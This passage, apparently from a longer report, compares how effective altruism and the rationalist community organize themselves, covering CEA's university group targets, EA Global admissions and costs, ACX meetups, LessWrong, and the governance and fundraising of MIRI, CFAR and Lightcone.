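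CEA set targets for each group to reach by the 2026–27 academic year:

- at least 8 newly engaged people a year taking significant action because of EA principles
- at least 50 students finishing an introductory fellowship
- 15 to 20 members attending EA Global or an EAGx conference

CEA reports that 235 people finished introductory fellowships across the pilot groups in 2025, up from 113 in 2024, and that the number of highly engaged members rose from 36 to 84. If there were still ten groups, each averaged about 24 graduates and 8 highly engaged members. On that basis, the groups were less than halfway to the fellowship target but seemed to have reached the engagement target. The engagement figure may overstate their success, because a highly engaged member is not necessarily new and may not yet have done anything significant. Some of the growth was also recovery, since several groups had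 to be revived, including Stanford's, whose 2020 version CEA holds up as a model.

It is unclear how far CEA can produce an exceptional group by design. In a 2022 discussion, people who remembered an early Stanford group said it had fewer than ten regular members, several of whom became prominent in EA or AI safety. One participant in the discussion had tried to replicate the group a couple of times, found it difficult, and wished they knew how.

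Pijpers also had mixed feelings about the focus on elite universities. He wrote that most of the talented people EA would want are elsewhere, and that he was sad that so few people have such outsized opportunities to shape the world. But he thought CEA should try to reach those few, now that it had a basic service for everyone else. He estimated that his team had spent about 20% of its time since May on the pilot programme and at least 30% on broad support. The team had fewer than three full-time-equivalent staff, and it announced in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA Groups Team* that it would skip its usual winter retreat for organizers and its summer internship to free up time for mentoring and the pilots.

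In a footnote to its plans, CEA acknowledged that some organizers had been overzealous. It said groups were now "pretty far from that world" and that it still wanted to emphasize humility and critical thinking. It also asked organizers not to pursue the targets naively. The request is sensible, but organizers who know the targets will find them hard to ignore.

### Advising an undecided student

Harri Besceli, the critic of CEA's growth strategy, managed Community Building Grants from 2018 to 2021. He regrets judging groups mainly by case studies of members who had gone on to potentially high-impact jobs, because the groups' organizers were often also giving members career advice. He says he would be very wary of sending students to a university careers counsellor who could keep their job only by steering students into particular careers.

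Suppose an organizer's grant is up for renewal in six months. A final-year biologist asks whether to take a job at a biosecurity organization, train as a doctor, or do a doctorate on a problem that few people in EA have heard of. The organizer privately thinks the doctorate is the best choice by a small margin, but only the biosecurity job would provide a case study before the renewal. A doctor might donate for forty years, but none of those donations would come in time to be reported. The organizer would also have nothing to report if the student decided to think for another year, which could easily be the wisest choice.

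The organizer can bias the student's decision without lying. They might introduce the student to two people who work in biosecurity and to nobody in other fields, or forward a job advertisement the day before its deadline. Both acts are kind, and the student sees the organizer as a helpful friend and probably doesn't know how the organizer's funding works.

Case studies also affect which students get advice. Suppose one student has an 80% chance of landing a recognizably important job without help and a 90% chance with it, while another has a 10% chance without help and a 30% chance with it. If the jobs are equally valuable, advising the second student does twice as much good, because it raises the chance by 20 percentage points instead of 10. But the first student, once advised, is three times as likely to become a case study, so an organizer who needs case studies has an incentive to advise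 the student who needs help less.

A funder can correct for some of this by asking what the student would have done otherwise. But that question doesn't address the biologist's case, because the organizer really might have changed the biologist's mind, and for the worse. It would be more useful to ask former advisees, including those who left the group, whether the conversations had helped them consider more options.

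Besceli doesn't know how much harm the system did, which he says is difficult to measure, and he only has a sense that funders still commonly judge groups this way. Many organizers presumably gave honest advice because they cared about the people they were advising. A funder who ignored results altogether would have to judge groups by attendance, or by how impressive an organizer seemed in an interview, and neither is obviously better. One reader of Besceli's essay said they found it very hard to trust any paid community builder, including priests and orchestra conductors, but also thought that people doing this work should have their performance measured, and couldn't reconcile the two views.

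Most student organizers no longer face the problem in this form, because they have no wage to lose and the published rules for Group Support Grants set no quota of career changes. Open Philanthropy ended stipends because of how they looked, but the change also removed a conflict of interest. Weaker versions of the problem remain. An unpaid organizer who hopes to work for an EA organization has reason to impress people there, and a pilot group has a target of eight people a year.

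### Getting into EA Global

EA Global is the Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA's) conference for people who are already committed to EA or could contribute unusually useful experience. One application covers every EA Global in a year. CEA planned three for 2026, in San Francisco, London and on the American East Coast. Rejected applicants can apply again once applications for the next conference have closed.

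*EA Global admissions bar*, which CEA's events team published ahead of the 2025 conferences, explains how the team decides whom to admit. One person reads each application, and one or two others look at borderline cases. Reviewers may search for the applicant online or contact references. They mainly consider whether the applicant understands EA's core ideas and whether the conference would help them do high-impact work or help others do it. Since 2024, reviewers have put less weight on knowledge of EA when an applicant has long experience in a relevant field.

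For example, the team says it welcomes applicants who work on an unpopular cause if they can explain why others are wrong to neglect it. It may reject someone who plans to improve the world by volunteering at an animal shelter and offers no further reasoning, or someone who mainly wants to meet like-minded people. It has no quotas for causes. Requests for travel money don't affect admission, but in 2024, 216 people cancelled because they couldn't afford to attend.

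| Year | Applicants | Approved | Turned away (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,414 | 68% | 460 |
| 2021 | 1,768 | 92% | 140 |
| 2022 | 5,988 | 76% | 1,440 |
| 2023 | 4,036 | 76% | 960 |
| 2024 | 3,460 | 84% | 540 |

The 2021 rate is unusually high because CEA also invited people to attend online. The overall rates don't show the large difference between newcomers and others. CEA accepted about three quarters of undergraduate applicants in 2024, but only about half of first-time applicants to the Bay Area conference in 2025.

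Newcomers are meant to start at EAGx conferences and EA Summits. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *What are EA Global and EAGx Events?* explains that community members organize EAGx conferences with support from CEA's events team. Most serve a particular region and have a lower bar for admission than EA Global, though organizers do turn people away. The Centre's *Apply to run an EAGx or EA Summit* gives a typical attendance of 200 to 1,000 for EAGx conferences and an expected attendance of 30 to 300 for Summits. EA France's Paris Summit in September 2025 drew 240 people, including speakers and volunteers. Summits are now common, and EA Global's *Connect with others dedicated to doing good better* lists four between 5 and 13 December 2026, in Paris, Seattle, Boston and Bengaluru.

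*How much do EAGs cost and why* (2023) put the cost of the 2022 EA Global in San Francisco at $3.6 million, the most the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had ever spent on one. It gave a range of about $1,500 to $2,500 per person for EA Globals and $300 to $900 for EAGx conferences. These figures exclude staff salaries and other overheads, which would add about a quarter. CEA's *Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA Events Team activities* attributes the expense of EA Globals to the high fixed costs of professional events in Britain and the United States.

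Costs have since fallen sharply. The average was about $1,600 per person in 2024. *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025) reports that 1,596 people attended that year's London conference, the largest EA Global up to then, at a cost to CEA of about $850 each after ticket sales. Higher ticket income may therefore explain part of the fall. EAGx has become cheaper too. *EAGxAmsterdam 2025* (Herbert, 2026) reports 517 attendees at €387 each, down from €586 at the Dutch conference the year before.

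In May 2026, *David Solar's quick takes* reported that London already had more applications than in 2025 and looked likely to set another record. Solar added that the admissions bar was "more accessible than people often assume", a point CEA had been trying to make for some time.

### Should anyone be able to attend?

CEA's efforts to seem more welcoming follow a dispute that began when Scott Alexander's *Open EA Global* (2022) proposed abolishing admissions. Alexander noted that about 1,500 people had attended the last EA Global, compared with 13,000 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. EA Global was small because CEA wanted it to be, and he thought this was a bad choice.

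Part of his case was that rejection hurts people. He quoted a story about a volunteer who was told one year that they were not impressive enough to attend. When the organizers later begged for help, the volunteer took great pleasure in refusing. *My personal story of rejection from EA Global* is a similar account by a physician who had spent more than ten years on EA work and had chosen medicine partly because the movement then recommended earning money to donate. CEA rejected the physician's application to the London conference, and the physician had still heard nothing four months after applying to the Washington one.

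Alexander also doubted that anyone can identify promising people. In 2020 he and the journalist Kelsey Piper had advised a room of ambitious students who had planned their careers in detail, whereas in his own early twenties he taught English for $20,000 a year at a Japanese company that soon went bankrupt. He worried that a selective conference would admit people who fit the movement's existing ideas and miss those with new ones. The conversation he remembered best from the 2017 conference was with a working-class recovering alcoholic who argued for reducing the social pressure to drink.

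Alexander added that some good people never apply. He had stopped applying because he didn't want to take a place from a keen student, and when he mentioned this in a group of five, two others said they had done the same. He suggested letting everyone into the conference and restricting only the networking app.

Eli Nathan, who ran EA Global for CEA, replied that Alexander would not have displaced anybody, because CEA admitted everyone who met its standard. But readers had received acceptance emails asking them to give up their place to another applicant if they couldn't come, and CEA's own website said that limited space was the most common reason for rejection. Nathan said that the wording was out of date and changed it. So the scrupulous people who stayed away had misunderstood the process, largely because CEA had described it wrongly.

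Nathan said that attendees consistently found one-to-one conversations the most valuable part of the conference. He argued that very new people get less out of them and would do better to learn the basics first, and that experienced people, whom everyone else wants to meet, might stop coming if the event were open. He said some had told CEA this privately but found it hard to say publicly because it sounds elitist. He also wanted to be able to exclude people who had caused problems before. He said EA Global exists to improve the world, not to make effective altruists happy, but accepted that rejecting people would be a mistake if it left the world worse off.

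Alexander estimated the harm using figures he called made up. If CEA rejected 1,000 people a year, and 5% left EA in anger or discouragement while another 5% drifted away who would have stayed had they attended, EA would lose 100 people a year. His guess about rejections was too low for 2022, when CEA turned away about 1,440 people, and nobody has tested the percentages. Nathan said that CEA had studied this internally and found a real but relatively small discouragement effect. CEA was more worried about people who never applied.

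They never agreed on how admitting more people would make the conference worse for the most sought-after attendees. Nathan worried that attendees would spend less of their time on the most valuable conversations, many of which happen by chance rather than through the app. Alexander replied that an expert on plant-based meat is already surrounded by epidemiologists and AI researchers, and probably has to plan meetings carefully to find anyone in the same field. He didn't see why doubling the crowd would make chance meetings much less productive. Habryka also favored selection, because he thought admissions were one of the few ways anyone could steer EA's culture as the movement grew. He said he would probably stop attending an open conference.

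CEA has since kept the admissions bar but changed how it describes it. In *EA Global admissions bar*, CEA wrote that many people who would clearly get in were not applying, possibly because they thought the standard was high, and that it wanted them to apply. This supports Alexander's point about scrupulous people, though CEA also attributed the fall in applications to smaller travel budgets and weak marketing.

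One reader called the news that CEA had approved 84% of applications "a real spit in the face" to people it had rejected. Others asked why CEA didn't admit everyone. CEA replied that its bar keeps unsuitable people from applying, so removing it might bring in many more unsuitable people than the 16% of applicants it currently rejects. This is a reasonable worry, but CEA cannot know how large the effect would be without removing the bar.

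Size alone no longer looks like a good reason for caution. After the 2016 conference, which had about 1,000 people, attendees complained that it was too big and that they got lost in the crowd. The 2025 London conference was more than 50% larger and received the highest recommendation score CEA had recorded for an EA Global, 9.07 out of 10. An app for finding people to meet probably helped. But CEA had selected the attendees, and the survey did not include the people CEA had turned away.

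## The case for self-organization: meetups, blogs and founder-led organizations

Anyone can attend an ACX meetup without applying. Scott Alexander lists upcoming meetups on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, twice a year, and *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026) says, "If you're reading this, you're invited." The invitation includes people who hate the blog, although Alexander tries not to choose them as hosts.

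Rationalists mostly defend self-organization in passing, in advice to organizers and fundraising appeals. They argue that small gatherings cost almost nothing, so people can try many and drop the ones that fail. They also argue that the community can outlive any one organization, that people who act on their own judgment learn from their mistakes, and that founders who don't need permission can attempt projects a committee would reject.

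### How an ACX meetup comes about

In spring 2026 a reader in Nashville asked in the comments on Astral Codex Ten whether anybody would come to a meetup in the city. The reader worried that only they and two friends read the blog there. After another reader expressed interest, the first chose a Saturday in April, outdoor tables at Vanderbilt University and food from an Italian restaurant, and promised to fill in Alexander's form for organizers.

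In Astral Codex Ten's *Spring Meetups Everywhere 2026* (2026), Alexander says organizers need only be able to fill in a web form and turn up. Volunteers enter a name, an email address, a place, a time and a date, and say how keen they are. Alexander advertises one meetup per city, so if several people volunteer there, he or his coordinator chooses between them. He wants unenthusiastic and unqualified people to volunteer too, because many cities would otherwise have nobody. CEA, by comparison, interviews student organizers before funding their group.

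Volunteers had until 26 March to fill in the form. Alexander planned to publish the list about a day later, and hosts could pick any date in April or May. He runs a similar round every autumn. LessWrong's staff create an event page for any host who hasn't made one. The host brings a sign, blank name tags and perhaps some snacks, and people mostly talk. Alexander warns hosts against compulsory activities such as slide presentations. He suggests setting out cards with questions to start conversations, such as how many feet of giraffe neck there are in the world.

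Alexander also wants hosts to interrupt the conversation and ask loudly whether anybody would like to organize regular meetups. Once somebody is the organizer, he thinks, other people start to respect them and become wary of doing anything on their own initiative. Hosting even one meetup therefore gives a person a little unearned authority, and Alexander would like them to offer it to someone else.

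Attendance at meetups ranges from zero to more than a hundred. One group reported on Astral Codex Ten (ACX) that no newcomers came in 2026, only its three regulars. After several meetups that nobody attended, an organizer in Baghdad now asks people to write before coming. But in Hobart, Australia, an ACX meetup led to the founding of the local effective altruism group.

Skyler, the coordinator Alexander calls the "meetups czar", thinks that failures hardly matter. He pointed out on Astral Codex Ten that if nobody comes to a meetup in a coffee shop, the organizer has spent an hour there reading a book. So when people doubt that their city has enough readers, he tells them to try it and find out. The best argument for low overhead is that Skyler can let almost anyone try, because he loses so little when they fail, while CEA has to decide which groups and events deserve its staff's time.

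The network has also survived a change of coordinator. In 2022, when Mingyuan was coordinator, volunteers arranged meetups in 205 cities, according to Astral Codex Ten. Skyler had taken over by Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 267* in 2023, when Alexander added the spring round. Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere 2024* listed 171 cities, and the lists for autumn 2025 and spring 2026 each covered more than 180. There are now two rounds a year instead of one, so the fall since 2022 does not mean that readers meet less often. These figures count cities where somebody volunteered and don't show how many people came.

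### What the czar does

Skyler's main job is to keep the list accurate. When a venue in Bangkok closed shortly before a meetup, the organizer's wife asked in the blog's comments for a correction, and Skyler made it. He also reimburses hosts for food and name tags, keeps a record of past attendance and has run an online conference for organizers.

He has some discretion over which meetups appear. If two hosts are within about 30 to 60 minutes of each other, he often lists only one, because he prefers one big gathering to several small ones. When readers south of London said the London meetup would be inconvenient for people there, he deferred to their knowledge of the area and offered to add another. Outside these two rounds, he leaves organizers alone and encourages people to start smaller groups closer to home.

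He also writes advice for organizers under the name Screwtape, and they are free to ignore it. *Irresponsible and Unreasonable Takes on Meetups Organizing*, which he wrote at one in the morning after running a large gathering, is franker than most of this advice. In it, he tells organizers to choose a time, place and subject that suit them. Boston's regular meetup is on Wednesdays because he was free then. Reading groups on Yudkowsky's Sequences are popular, but he doesn't run them when he is organizing for himself because he doesn't enjoy them much.

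This makes sense for volunteers, even if it sounds selfish. Someone who enjoys an event will probably run it again, and one commenter added that the event will attract regulars with the same tastes. The drawback is that a city's only group may be a poor fit for many local readers, even if it suits its organizer very well. Screwtape answers that they can start their own, and in Boston almost anyone can announce a meetup on the group's chat server. Dissatisfied readers have less choice in a town with only a few readers.

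### Blogs and votes instead of a committee

Alexander has found that many readers are vaguely interested in meetups but don't go until he makes a fuss about them. He called the spring round a "Schelling time" for people who want to attend only every few months. The name comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without communicating. Each person picks the option they expect the others to pick, as two friends who lose each other at a station might both go to the main clock. Alexander can't order anyone to attend, but a date on his widely read blog works the same way because readers know that other readers have seen it.

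Scott Alexander can also direct readers to other people's projects. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 413*, he promoted a fundraiser for Lightcone and told readers that its staff do the hard work behind many of the community resources they enjoy.

LessWrong sets an agenda through voting. Writers submit posts on whatever they like, moderators reject the unsuitable ones, and readers vote on the rest. A post's score, called karma, is a rough measure of what readers want more of. Popular posts get replies and further posts on the same subject, so a topic can become important to the community without anyone planning it.

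In November 2025 a small group of writers noticeably changed LessWrong. Lightcone Infrastructure ran a programme called Inkhaven, in which 41 people paid to stay at Lighthaven and publish something every day. Lightcone reports that they wrote 212 of the 748 posts on LessWrong that month, or 28%, and 11 of the 20 with the most karma. Their posts averaged 50 karma, compared with 27.8 for everyone else's. One reader, who had thought in September that writers were catering to the lowest common denominator, found November's posts much more varied and interesting.

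None of the 41 needed an editor to approve a new direction for the site, but they depended on Lightcone, which owned the building, recruited them and ran the website. Voting decides which posts succeed, but the people who run the site can influence who writes for it.

They also decide which posts readers get to vote on. The number of new posts more than tripled in 2025, and many broke LessWrong's rules on AI-written text. Habryka, who runs Lightcone, spent much of the year on moderation and announced some prominent bans. His staff also built a personalized front-page feed, which he thinks still shows too many old posts. So although no committee chooses LessWrong's topics, a small staff has a good deal of power over what people read.

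Habryka lists subjects that LessWrong took up early as evidence that the results are good, including deep learning, cryptocurrency, COVID-19 and the discovery that many scientific findings did not replicate. He calls this an imperfect test. A fair one would also count the subjects LessWrong took up early that came to nothing. Brennan, who wrote about abusive rationalist groups, agrees that rationalists were right about the pandemic and among the first to warn about AI, but adds that their clearest successes concern events in the outside world, not human nature.

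### The argument for independent judgment

Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and now its executive director, argues for letting people act on their own judgment. In CFAR's December 2025 appeal for donations, she compares this to learning chess. A player who makes the moves that look good to them learns what was wrong with those moves from how their opponent responds. Someone who plays a friend's suggestions learns less, because the mistakes are the friend's. She therefore wants everyone who gives CFAR time or money to have their own reason to think it will help with something they care about, and to be able to see whether it did.

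Between 2012 and 2020, before she reached this view, she was frightened about AI all the time and judged workshop guests largely by whether they might do AI safety research, donate money or spread rationalist ideas. She thinks that she and other leaders passed this attitude on and so made the community of former guests narrower. She prefers the people who met through the blog Overcoming Bias between 2007 and 2011. She thinks they had broad interests and didn't form a school of thought.

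Harri Besceli makes a similar complaint about EA's engagement funnel, but CFAR's own leaders narrowed its culture without a central steward imposing a funnel on it. Salamon's history therefore supports independent judgment better than it supports founder-led organizations.

Chess also suits her argument unusually well because an opponent can punish a bad move within minutes, while someone who works to prevent an AI catastrophe may never learn whether they helped. Salamon's solution is to stop asking staff and guests to make sacrifices for distant benefits. If they can't see that CFAR is doing them good in the near or medium term, she doesn't want them to continue. This works for a workshop but is much harder to apply to organizations that exist to affect how humanity handles AI.

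People also differ in how well they think for themselves. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, told Brennan that some rationalists reject mainstream experts and then can't reach good conclusions alone. She said others let someone other than the usual authorities think for them. Salamon similarly fears that workshop guests who get used to following instructions about their own minds would be easier for a cult leader to exploit.

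### Room for odd projects

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2025) told donors that it wants the freedom to try a number of "weird things", each with a small chance of working, without having to justify every one exhaustively. If an organization tries ten independent projects that each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, but a committee that considered them one at a time might reject all ten.

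The calculation holds only if the ten projects are independent. If they all rest on the same founder's view of how AI will develop, and that view is wrong, they may all fail together. A community with many founders who disagree is better protected against such an error than one with a single bold founder, which is an argument for having several organizations.

Lightcone provides some of the best examples of what a founder can do. Habryka calls its Lighthaven campus, which covers about 30,000 square feet, a "truly crazy and weird and ambitious project". In 2025 the campus had its busiest year and came fairly close to covering its costs. Lightcone also built the website for *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of how powerful AI might arrive. The site has had more than nine million views.

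In October 2025, Lightcone spent a week building a website for *Deciding to Win*, a report urging the Democratic Party to moderate its positions. Habryka recalls that the work took about three all-nighters. He admits this was a strange project for Lightcone but thinks better American government would improve humanity's chances. The report's team asked him to add that they had hired Lightcone for its skill at building websites and did not endorse its other work or its philosophy.

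An organization that had promised to represent a whole movement would find it hard to approve a project like this. Lightcone was free to pursue it, but there is no outside check on whether it used that freedom well. Habryka estimates that Lightcone deserves about 30% of the credit for the impact of *AI 2027* and would "naively" deserve 35% for *Deciding to Win*. He gives his reasons and says that his estimates of this kind leave out most of the complexity, but he is still assessing his own work.

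### Who decides at MIRI, CFAR and Lightcone

Brennan says that Yudkowsky's distance from community building goes back to Benton House, the first rationalist group house, and that he surrounds himself with people who disagree with him. Brennan may slightly overstate this distance. Salamon says she first took up CFAR at Yudkowsky's suggestion, and *Meetups & Local Communities*, a collection of posts about local groups compiled by mingyuan, Ravid and Multicore, includes one he addressed to the New York group about 15 years ago, though neither amounts to running a community.

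Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, does have formal power there as chair of the board. According to MIRI, Malo Bourgon became chief executive and took on much more authority over decisions. Nate Soares, who previously led the organization, became president and kept a seat on the board. The board of an American charity can normally dismiss its chief executive, so Bourgon answers to a board that includes Yudkowsky and Soares. They are better placed to notice if Bourgon departs from their strategy than if the strategy is wrong.

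MIRI has nevertheless reversed its strategy twice. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the first change to 2013, when MIRI put less effort into public outreach and more into mathematical research. Soares and Yudkowsky later lost hope in the lines of research they had thought most promising and found nothing to replace them. In 2024 MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research. MIRI (2025) says its communications and governance teams are now working towards an international halt to the race to build superintelligence.

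MIRI's change of strategy is the strongest evidence for founder-led organizations. Researchers whose jobs depend on a research programme have a strong reason to keep it going, and few organizations give up their main work because their leaders decide it isn't succeeding. One reader of the strategy MIRI (2024) announced admired its humility, but another wondered whether people hired for technical knowledge and optimism about research could do policy and outreach instead. The change was easier because MIRI had just over two years of reserves (MIRI, 2024) and didn't need to win over new donors immediately.

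CFAR almost stopped when Salamon came to doubt that the kind of organization she had been running could make things better. It had run about sixty retreats of four days or more between 2012 and 2020, with about 1,900 attendances in all. It then went into what she calls hibernation for about five years, though it ran four free workshops in the Czech Republic in autumn 2022. EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* lists Salamon, Jesse Liptrap and Michael Blume as the board in that period. The other two could in principle have outvoted her, but a board can't easily make a founder teach workshops she no longer believes in.

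When CFAR announced its return in 2025, Salamon asked people to call it "A" Center for Applied Rationality instead of "the" Center, because she didn't want it to look like the one official home of rationality. Its teachers now work very part-time. She thinks this is healthier for them, and it also makes CFAR easier to close, since nobody's whole livelihood depends on it.

Habryka's team used to be legally part of CFAR, its fiscal sponsor, which received donations on the team's behalf and handled some of its administration. Habryka then set up a new charity, which Lightcone Infrastructure said he would run, and many of the staff moved with him. He makes the large decisions there, at times against opposition. For example, his staff disagreed about rebuilding LessWrong's software, but the work went ahead and took about eight months of staff time.

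Lightcone Infrastructure also changed its approach to property. It ran shared offices in 2022 and early 2023, then turned to renovating the Rose Garden Inn, a Berkeley hotel that became Lighthaven. The hotel gave it a source of income, but also a mortgage with $1 million a year in interest.

### Who pays

MIRI, CFAR and Lightcone Infrastructure all asked the public for money in the winter of 2025–26. It was MIRI's first fundraiser in six years, and MIRI called the goal ambitious. CFAR and Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* give some idea of how the other two fundraisers went.

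| | MIRI | CFAR | Lightcone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | $6 million | $125,000, or ideally $200,000 | $2 million to maintain operations, ideally $3 million |
| Result | $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching funds | Below its goal | $1.46 million by June 2026 |
| Safety margin | Just over two years of reserves in late 2024 | About four months of money, and a venue it could sell | Expected to close if it raised less than $1.4 million |

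Lightcone spent $3.1 million more than it earned in 2025. Lighthaven accounted for about $400,000 of this, LessWrong and other projects for $1.7 million, and a late interest payment for the remaining $1 million. Donations almost exactly covered this shortfall. Habryka wrote that if Lightcone closed, he would sell Lighthaven and find somewhere for LessWrong's posts, but he didn't expect to run the site on a much smaller budget.

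CFAR hoped to hold about four of its main workshops in 2026. It held one in January and scheduled the second for 30 September. Salamon had warned that if CFAR couldn't pay its way under its new principles, she would rather close it than go back to the old ones. Most of its donors before 2020 cared about AI risk and gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help in some other way, but Salamon no longer offers donors those reasons to give.

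These finances weaken the claim that the community has no single point of failure, because a shortage of money from one funder would affect MIRI, CFAR and Lightcone. The three have separate boards and leaders, but all have received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker financed largely by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The fund provided MIRI's matching funds and gave CFAR $150,000 in 2025. Habryka says it is the only large philanthropic foundation able to fund Lightcone's work, since Coefficient Giving no longer recommends grants to Lightcone. Even at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, about half of the people who recommend grants have historically had to recuse themselves when Lightcone applied, because many of them are friends with its staff.

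Local meetups depend much less on money, though self-organization is better at keeping existing groups going than at helping new people find them. If Lightcone closed, people in Boston could still meet in a bar on Wednesdays, but they would lose the event pages and the map. If Alexander also stopped publishing his lists, fewer newcomers would find the meetups.

### Who can overrule a founder?

Duncan Sabien, CFAR's curriculum director for much of the time before he left in 2019, publicly advised people not to attend its new workshops. He said he had seen certain staff put their own aims ahead of guests' interests, though he thought this was not a problem for at least 95% of participants. In 2022 he had emailed at least one of these staff to say they should leave any such project to others, and he said he got no reply. He wouldn't give details, and another commenter replied that a warning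 without them could count against CFAR for years because nobody would know how to answer it.

Salamon mentioned Sabien's objection in her appeal for donations, along with quieter doubts from old friends and colleagues. She said a large majority of those she had heard from were enthusiastic. She wrote that before 2020, public criticism made her panic, because she thought staff would lose heart if even a small minority said they were doing it wrong. She sometimes felt she had to withhold information about CFAR's plans so that people couldn't criticize them. She now wants to be able to publish the objections and go ahead anyway.

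This is more honest, but it doesn't give the critics any power. Salamon suggests donors have some. She chose a fundraising post to announce that CFAR might bring back a co-founder it had once excluded from staff roles, because readers who disagreed could easily decide not to give. Yet she also wrote that CFAR would probably continue if nobody donated, since selling its venue in Bodega Bay would cover its costs for a few years. She would stop if guests regretted coming and nobody wanted to be involved, but by then some guests would already have had the experience Sabien warned about.

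Lightcone is less free to ignore its donors because it has so little money in reserve. Habryka published an almost 15,000-word account of its work, including its finances and the amount of funding below which he would close it, and invited questions about anything, including salaries. A founder with one generous patron would have had less reason to write it. But donors can only choose whether to fund Lightcone. Someone who values LessWrong but dislikes one of Habryka's decisions has no vote on it, and withholding money might close the site.

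CEA's critics have a similar problem, since its members don't elect anyone either. But CEA has promised to look after a whole movement, so people can hold it to that promise. Salamon says CFAR is one group among many, which gives her more freedom and her critics less to complain about. Habryka has given his critics more grounds for complaint, because he describes Lightcone's staff as leaders of the rationality and AI safety communities and says they try to take responsibility for how effective those communities are as a whole.

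### Tired volunteers and unclaimed work

A network in more than 180 cities has low overhead partly because one overworked person does so much. When Screwtape wrote his late-night advice, he had slept about twelve hours in the previous three days and had spent the weekend worrying that guests might burn down the hostel or poison themselves with unregulated drugs. In the post he joked about czars who live on grants and "too many second jobs". In spring 2026 Alexander warned hosts that Skyler would be slower than usual to answer email and that reimbursements would probably be late too.

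Local organizers get tired as well. In 2022, the host in Perth, Australia, wrote that she ran one meetup a year and asked anyone who wanted to take over to do so. A different person hosted the meetup there in 2026, so the city stayed on the list, but plenty of small towns will have nobody to take over.

Rationalists reply that people should do less and enjoy it more. Screwtape tells organizers to run only the events they want to attend, and Salamon has moved her teachers to part-time work after years in which many staff worked more than 60 hours a week. Both changes should reduce exhaustion, but they leave dull jobs, such as processing receipts, undone unless somebody happens to like them.

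Habryka replies that Lightcone looks for such gaps, and that he wants his staff to fix any coordination failure and provide anything else the community needs but lacks. Lightcone has done this well in some cases. It helped build the system that the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses to combine the judgments of many grant evaluators, and several funders have used that system to distribute more than $100 million over five years. Lightcone also now acts as fiscal sponsor for several small projects, mostly without charging the usual 6% to 12% of their income. Salamon says that Lightcone has largely taken over CFAR's old role of introducing newcomers to the community's ideas and customs, and has done it spectacularly well.

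Nobody planned that last handover, in which work moved from one founder-led organization to another, so it is decent evidence that a self-organized community can replace what it loses. But Habryka admits that some gaps stay open. Lightcone did less to improve the funding system in 2025 than in earlier years, largely because it couldn't get funding for the work.

### What newcomers find

An ACX host, unlike the organizer of an EA group, doesn't offer newcomers an introductory course or careers advice, and only has to provide a sign and a place to sit. This may be exactly right for someone who wants interesting company. Brennan thinks it can disappoint people who come to the community through the Sequences, because many of them hope for an authority who will change how they think and give them a part in saving humanity.

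One of Brennan's interviewees believed that early rationalists had helped each other learn useful skills and become independent, then "pulled the ladder up behind them" once they were doing well. In this account, struggling newcomers were left vulnerable to anyone who offered help, including the leaders of abusive groups. Brennan isn't sure this is right, and thinks the community still supports many traumatized or transgender people while failing many others. A central organization wouldn't necessarily do better, since most people with serious problems need things that a conference team can't provide, but it could at least make it somebody's job to notice them.

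Some organizers take on that job voluntarily. Screwtape tries to sit down with every new attendee for a few minutes to ask how they found the community and what is bothering them. At the large gathering he ran before writing his post, he told everyone three times to introduce themselves to a stranger. The third time, he also told them to ask for the formula for Bayes' theorem.

People who never attend are harder to help. One reader of Alexander's spring announcement had wanted to go to a meetup for years but listed reasons not to, including being too stupid to count as a rationalist and too poor by the standards of the blog's readers. Other commenters told the reader to just go. One said that someone had condescended to them about physics at their first meetup, but that going had still been worth it. Another, who had once been just as nervous, called going one of their better decisions. The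 open invitation had not been enough for this reader, and the only encouragement came from strangers in the comments.

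## The view that both communities are mixtures

William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, argued in 2023 that the movement had the disadvantages of both centralization and decentralization. Many people thought that somebody ran it, so they held its leaders responsible for whatever went wrong and left problems for them to solve. But nobody had the authority to coordinate it as tightly as those people assumed. On this view, neither "centralized" nor "decentralized" describes EA well, and the same is true of the rationalists.

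MacAskill had good evidence that power was concentrated. Open Philanthropy supplied around 70% of the money for EA movement building, and anyone whose project needed more than $1 million a year probably had to ask it for funding. Effective Ventures housed most of the movement-building work. All 17 senior figures he named, including himself, had held posts at Open Philanthropy or senior posts at Effective Ventures.

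Yet none of the 17 could give orders to the movement. Nobody owns a trademark on "effective altruism", so anyone can use the term in a project's name. MacAskill called EA a "do-ocracy", in which the people who take on a job decide how to do it. For example, Emma Abele and James Aung thought CEA was serving some student groups poorly, so they started the Global Challenges Project to serve them better. Open Philanthropy paid for it, although a company's head office would rarely fund a rival to one of its departments. Abele and Aung still needed the approval of Open Philanthropy, which also funded CEA.

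MacAskill also distinguished three reasons why one person might do what another wants: authority, as when a boss can punish a refusal; deference, when people trust someone's judgment without knowing the reasons for it; and persuasion, when they hear the reasons and agree. He thought EA had little authority but a moderate amount of deference and persuasion, and he wanted less deference. Money complicates these distinctions. Jonas Hallgren, in a comment on *How Democratic Is Effective Altruism — Really?* (2025), wrote that dependence on funders shapes people's incentives and standing in the community, and through them their thinking.

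### Where the money comes from

MacAskill took his 70% figure for Open Philanthropy's share from a public tally of known grants since 2012, leaving out money from FTX. The tally's first version missed many private donors, one of whom wrote that they alone had given more than three times its total for all "other donors". A revision in July 2023 raised the known total from $245 million to $290 million and the share of other donors from 1.5% to 9.6%, but Open Philanthropy's share fell only from 66% to 63%. Without FTX, Open Philanthropy's revised share is about 74%, so the correction did not undermine MacAskill's estimate.

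CEARCH, a research group that advises donors, used a broader definition that included charity evaluation and fundraising for effective charities. It counted $109 million in 2021, $193 million in 2022 and $117 million in 2023, again excluding FTX. Open Philanthropy gave $299 million of the $419 million total, or 71%.

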